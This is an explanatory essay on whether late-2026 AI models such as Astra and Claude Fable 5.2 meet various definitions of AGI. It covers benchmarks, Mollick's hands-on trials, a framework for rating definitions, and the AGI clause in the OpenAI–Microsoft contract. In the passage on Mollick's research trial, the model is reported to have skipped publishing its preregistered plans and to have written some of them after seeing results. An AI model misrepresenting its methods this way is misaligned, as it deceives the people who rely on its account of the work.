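Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. With tools, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. These benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI. Astra came closest to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, with 99.9% on one of the two harnesses, but ARC Prize had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

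Some older proposals are closer to pass-or-fail tests. In Turing's imitation game, a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the machine's design. For both tests, the Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models and has no result for Astra.

The list also includes Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Robot Student Test, which requires it to earn a university degree. Astra can't make coffee without a robot, and a week after its release there hadn't been enough time for it to earn a degree in the usual way. The Society acknowledges that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

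Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. It consists of ten very different tasks, and the two agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. If AGI only has to match ordinary people, this criticism is fair, and failing the test would be much weaker evidence against AGI than passing it would be in favour.

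The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's results. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a major open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. A company that combined the best results of all its systems could claim a breadth that no single system has.

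### The best case for the claimants

Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes the most generous view, held by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He considers generality separate from the level of intelligence. Those models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. In humans, language is a separate faculty, and people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such separation, so a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity.

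This is a good argument that language models aren't narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but it doesn't establish that they match people. It also gives Huang little support, because if the models of 2023 were already AGI, then AGI didn't arrive with Astra. Anyone who dates AGI to September 2026 needs a standard that Astra meets and earlier models don't.

Brockman's emphasis on computer use suggests one such standard. He told reporters that Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Someone claiming that Astra is AGI could also cite its results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games, and argue that critics keep raising the standard. Forrester similarly complains that independent experts push the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. If AGI only requires matching a typical skilled adult at most computer tasks, the case for the systems of late 2026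 is fairly strong.

Some objections to Astra seem to require more than this. Ben Goertzel told Musser that he had used the model and that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But a system can match people without doing anything beyond them, so the more relevant question is how much Goertzel can do that Astra can't.

### Verdicts by kind of definition

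| Kind of definition | Main evidence | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic work | Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Comparisons with workers across a representative set of jobs | Not shown |
| Percentile across tasks | Strong results in many domains; expert trials of Claude Fable 5.2 | A list of tasks and percentiles among skilled adults | Emerging AGI, yes; Competent AGI, plausible for computer work but unproven |
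| Efficient learning | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | Tests on other kinds of unfamiliar task, with known training data | Shown for one type of game |
| Battery of human abilities | GPT-5's 57% in 2025 | Published scores for the leading models of late 2026 | Unknown |

**Economic work.** Of the scores OpenAI reported, those on Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench are the most relevant to the definition in its charter, but they don't compare Astra with workers. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would put it ahead of employees if they completed 35% of the tasks, but far behind if they completed 90%. Both tests are also limited to work done on a computer, so they leave out jobs such as nursing and bricklaying.

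In the spring, Brockman said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. Even if that were true of every job, a person would still have to do the remaining 20%, so AI would do most of the work measured by tasks without doing any job completely.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes a test closer to a whole job. In November he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues.

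Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before the launch, partly because the model had assumed it could easily create infrastructure that didn't exist yet. The model's estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. Without a trial, nobody knows whether it could have run the business. Many human experts would probably have failed under the same conditions.

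Physical work is a larger gap. Yann LeCun replied to Musk that AI still hadn't achieved level-5 driving, which means driving without human help in all conditions. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), a user objects that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Both are right, since a car can carry passengers in some cities without being able to drive everywhere. But those cars run on specialised systems, so their success doesn't make a language model more general.

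**Percentile across tasks.** Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This is close to Competent AGI in the Levels of AGI framework, but covers only computer work. He concluded that Fable 5.2 "almost" met his definition and called it "Jagged AGI".

Mollick had asked the model to do original research in his own field. Its paper found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick considered the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis after every criticism and never cut anything. He had also told the model to preregister its methods, which means publicly committing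 to them in advance. But it never published the plans, and it wrote some of them when it already had earlier results.

The model also rebuilt a notoriously hard course on 35 major works of literature that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't detected any of them on its own.

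This is useful evidence because it covers long pieces of work in several domains, but it comes from one evaluator who chose the tasks. He also compared the AI with students on the business plan and the paper, although his definition refers to experts. A proper placement would need many skilled people to do the same tasks, with judges who didn't know which results came from the AI.

**Efficient learning.** Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so it has a better claim to being AGI under definitions based on efficient learning than earlier models did. But Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence.

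Other researchers argue that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On ARC-AGI-3, this objection applies more strongly to the 99.9% score than to the 62.7% score on the standard harness.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. LeCun similarly said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of driving data. One reply noted that the teenager also had 17 years of training, and Chollet's formula does count prior experience for both people and machines. But a 17-year-old has been awake for only about 100,000 hours, so the human still learns from far less data.

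Mollick's trials include a small test of learning outside ARC-AGI-3. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keyboard's lights and knob, and wrote six games on the first attempt. The model could already program, though the device may have been new to it.

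The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, based on ten human abilities, should give the clearest answer, but nobody can apply it to the 2026 models without their scores. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but Astra and Fable 5.2 may score differently. Graders would need to test the new systems over several days, with and without their memory tools.

Walsh predicted in September that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra couldn't. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra later scored only 92.4% on Google DeepMind's test of simple everyday questions, which gives his prediction some support. A few silly mistakes wouldn't disqualify a system under every definition, because people make them too, but they do count against a system that has to match people on every ability in a test battery.

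### What a definition needs before it can settle a claim

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the public evidence can't show Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones offers a way to judge the definitions themselves. The framework, from June 2026, rates each one low, partial or high on five criteria:

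- **Test:** competent people can agree on whether a system has met the definition.
- **Breadth:** a system has to succeed across very different domains, chosen before anyone sees its results, or transfer its skill to new conditions.
- **Autonomy:** the definition states whether a system has to set its own goals.
- **Standard:** it specifies which people, or what other standard, a system has to match.
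- **Stability:** its meaning stays the same over time, so that old results remain comparable with new ones.

| Kind of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
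| Battery of human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the results into a total, because a technically good definition can still be controlled by a company that benefits from it.

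The paper applies the framework to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Someone making this claim could test it by choosing some tasks and comparing scores. The battery of human abilities sets a stricter test, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities, including memory. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support the claim under the looser test but not the stricter one, so the claim can't be settled unless the person making it specifies which test they mean.

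Huang's claims also have problems under this framework. His September post contained no definition to rate. His March definition describes an event that people could recognise, but it would rate low on breadth because a single successful app would satisfy it.

Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. For example, Claude Opus 5 has since far exceeded the 2025 competition results on ARC-AGI-2. The ratings of the definitions don't depend on such scores, but one person assigned all the ratings, and nobody has yet tested whether other evaluators would agree.

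The "high" rating for the test of efficient learning seems too generous. The ARC benchmarks give precise scores, but there is no score at which everyone agrees that a system is AGI. When Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize said this didn't make it AGI.

### Is a vague term useless?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues against people who call the term AGI incoherent that a place with vague boundaries can still be a clear destination from far away. Someone who leaves Madrid for the Alps knows which way to drive without knowing exactly where the mountains begin. The boundary matters only when the driver reaches the foothills and has to decide whether to stop.

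The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point to TRT World in 2024. He said the differences between definitions hardly mattered when AGI was very far off, but become more apparent as it gets closer.

This is a good defence of how researchers used the term in 2007, when nearly every definition distinguished AGI from programs like Deep Blue, but it is less helpful for deciding whether Astra counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones also accepts that a vague term can be good enough for coordinating people's work, but that a public verdict needs more precision. A contract whose terms change when AGI is achieved needs an exact boundary.

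### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract. According to public reports, the terms in force from 2019 let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether it had achieved AGI, even though that decision affected its obligations to Microsoft. Bostrom joked in 2024 that, for practical purposes, AGI was the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to cut those obligations.

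Microsoft and OpenAI changed their arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI.

Under such a clause, billions of dollars can depend on how AGI is defined. Suppose a company owes its partner 20% of its revenue until AGI arrives, and earns $50 billion a year. If AGI were declared a year earlier, the company would keep $10 billion that would otherwise go to the partner. The company would therefore prefer a definition that its current system meets, and the partner would prefer one that requires another breakthrough. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but its members would still have needed a definition.

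In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said they hadn't changed their contractual definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. Two months later they agreed new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026) concluded from the wording on payments that the AGI clause no longer applied.

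The published terms give no reason for the companies' change and leave unclear whether the expert panel still has a role. At Astra's launch in September, Brockman confirmed that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, the same announcement could have started a dispute over OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.
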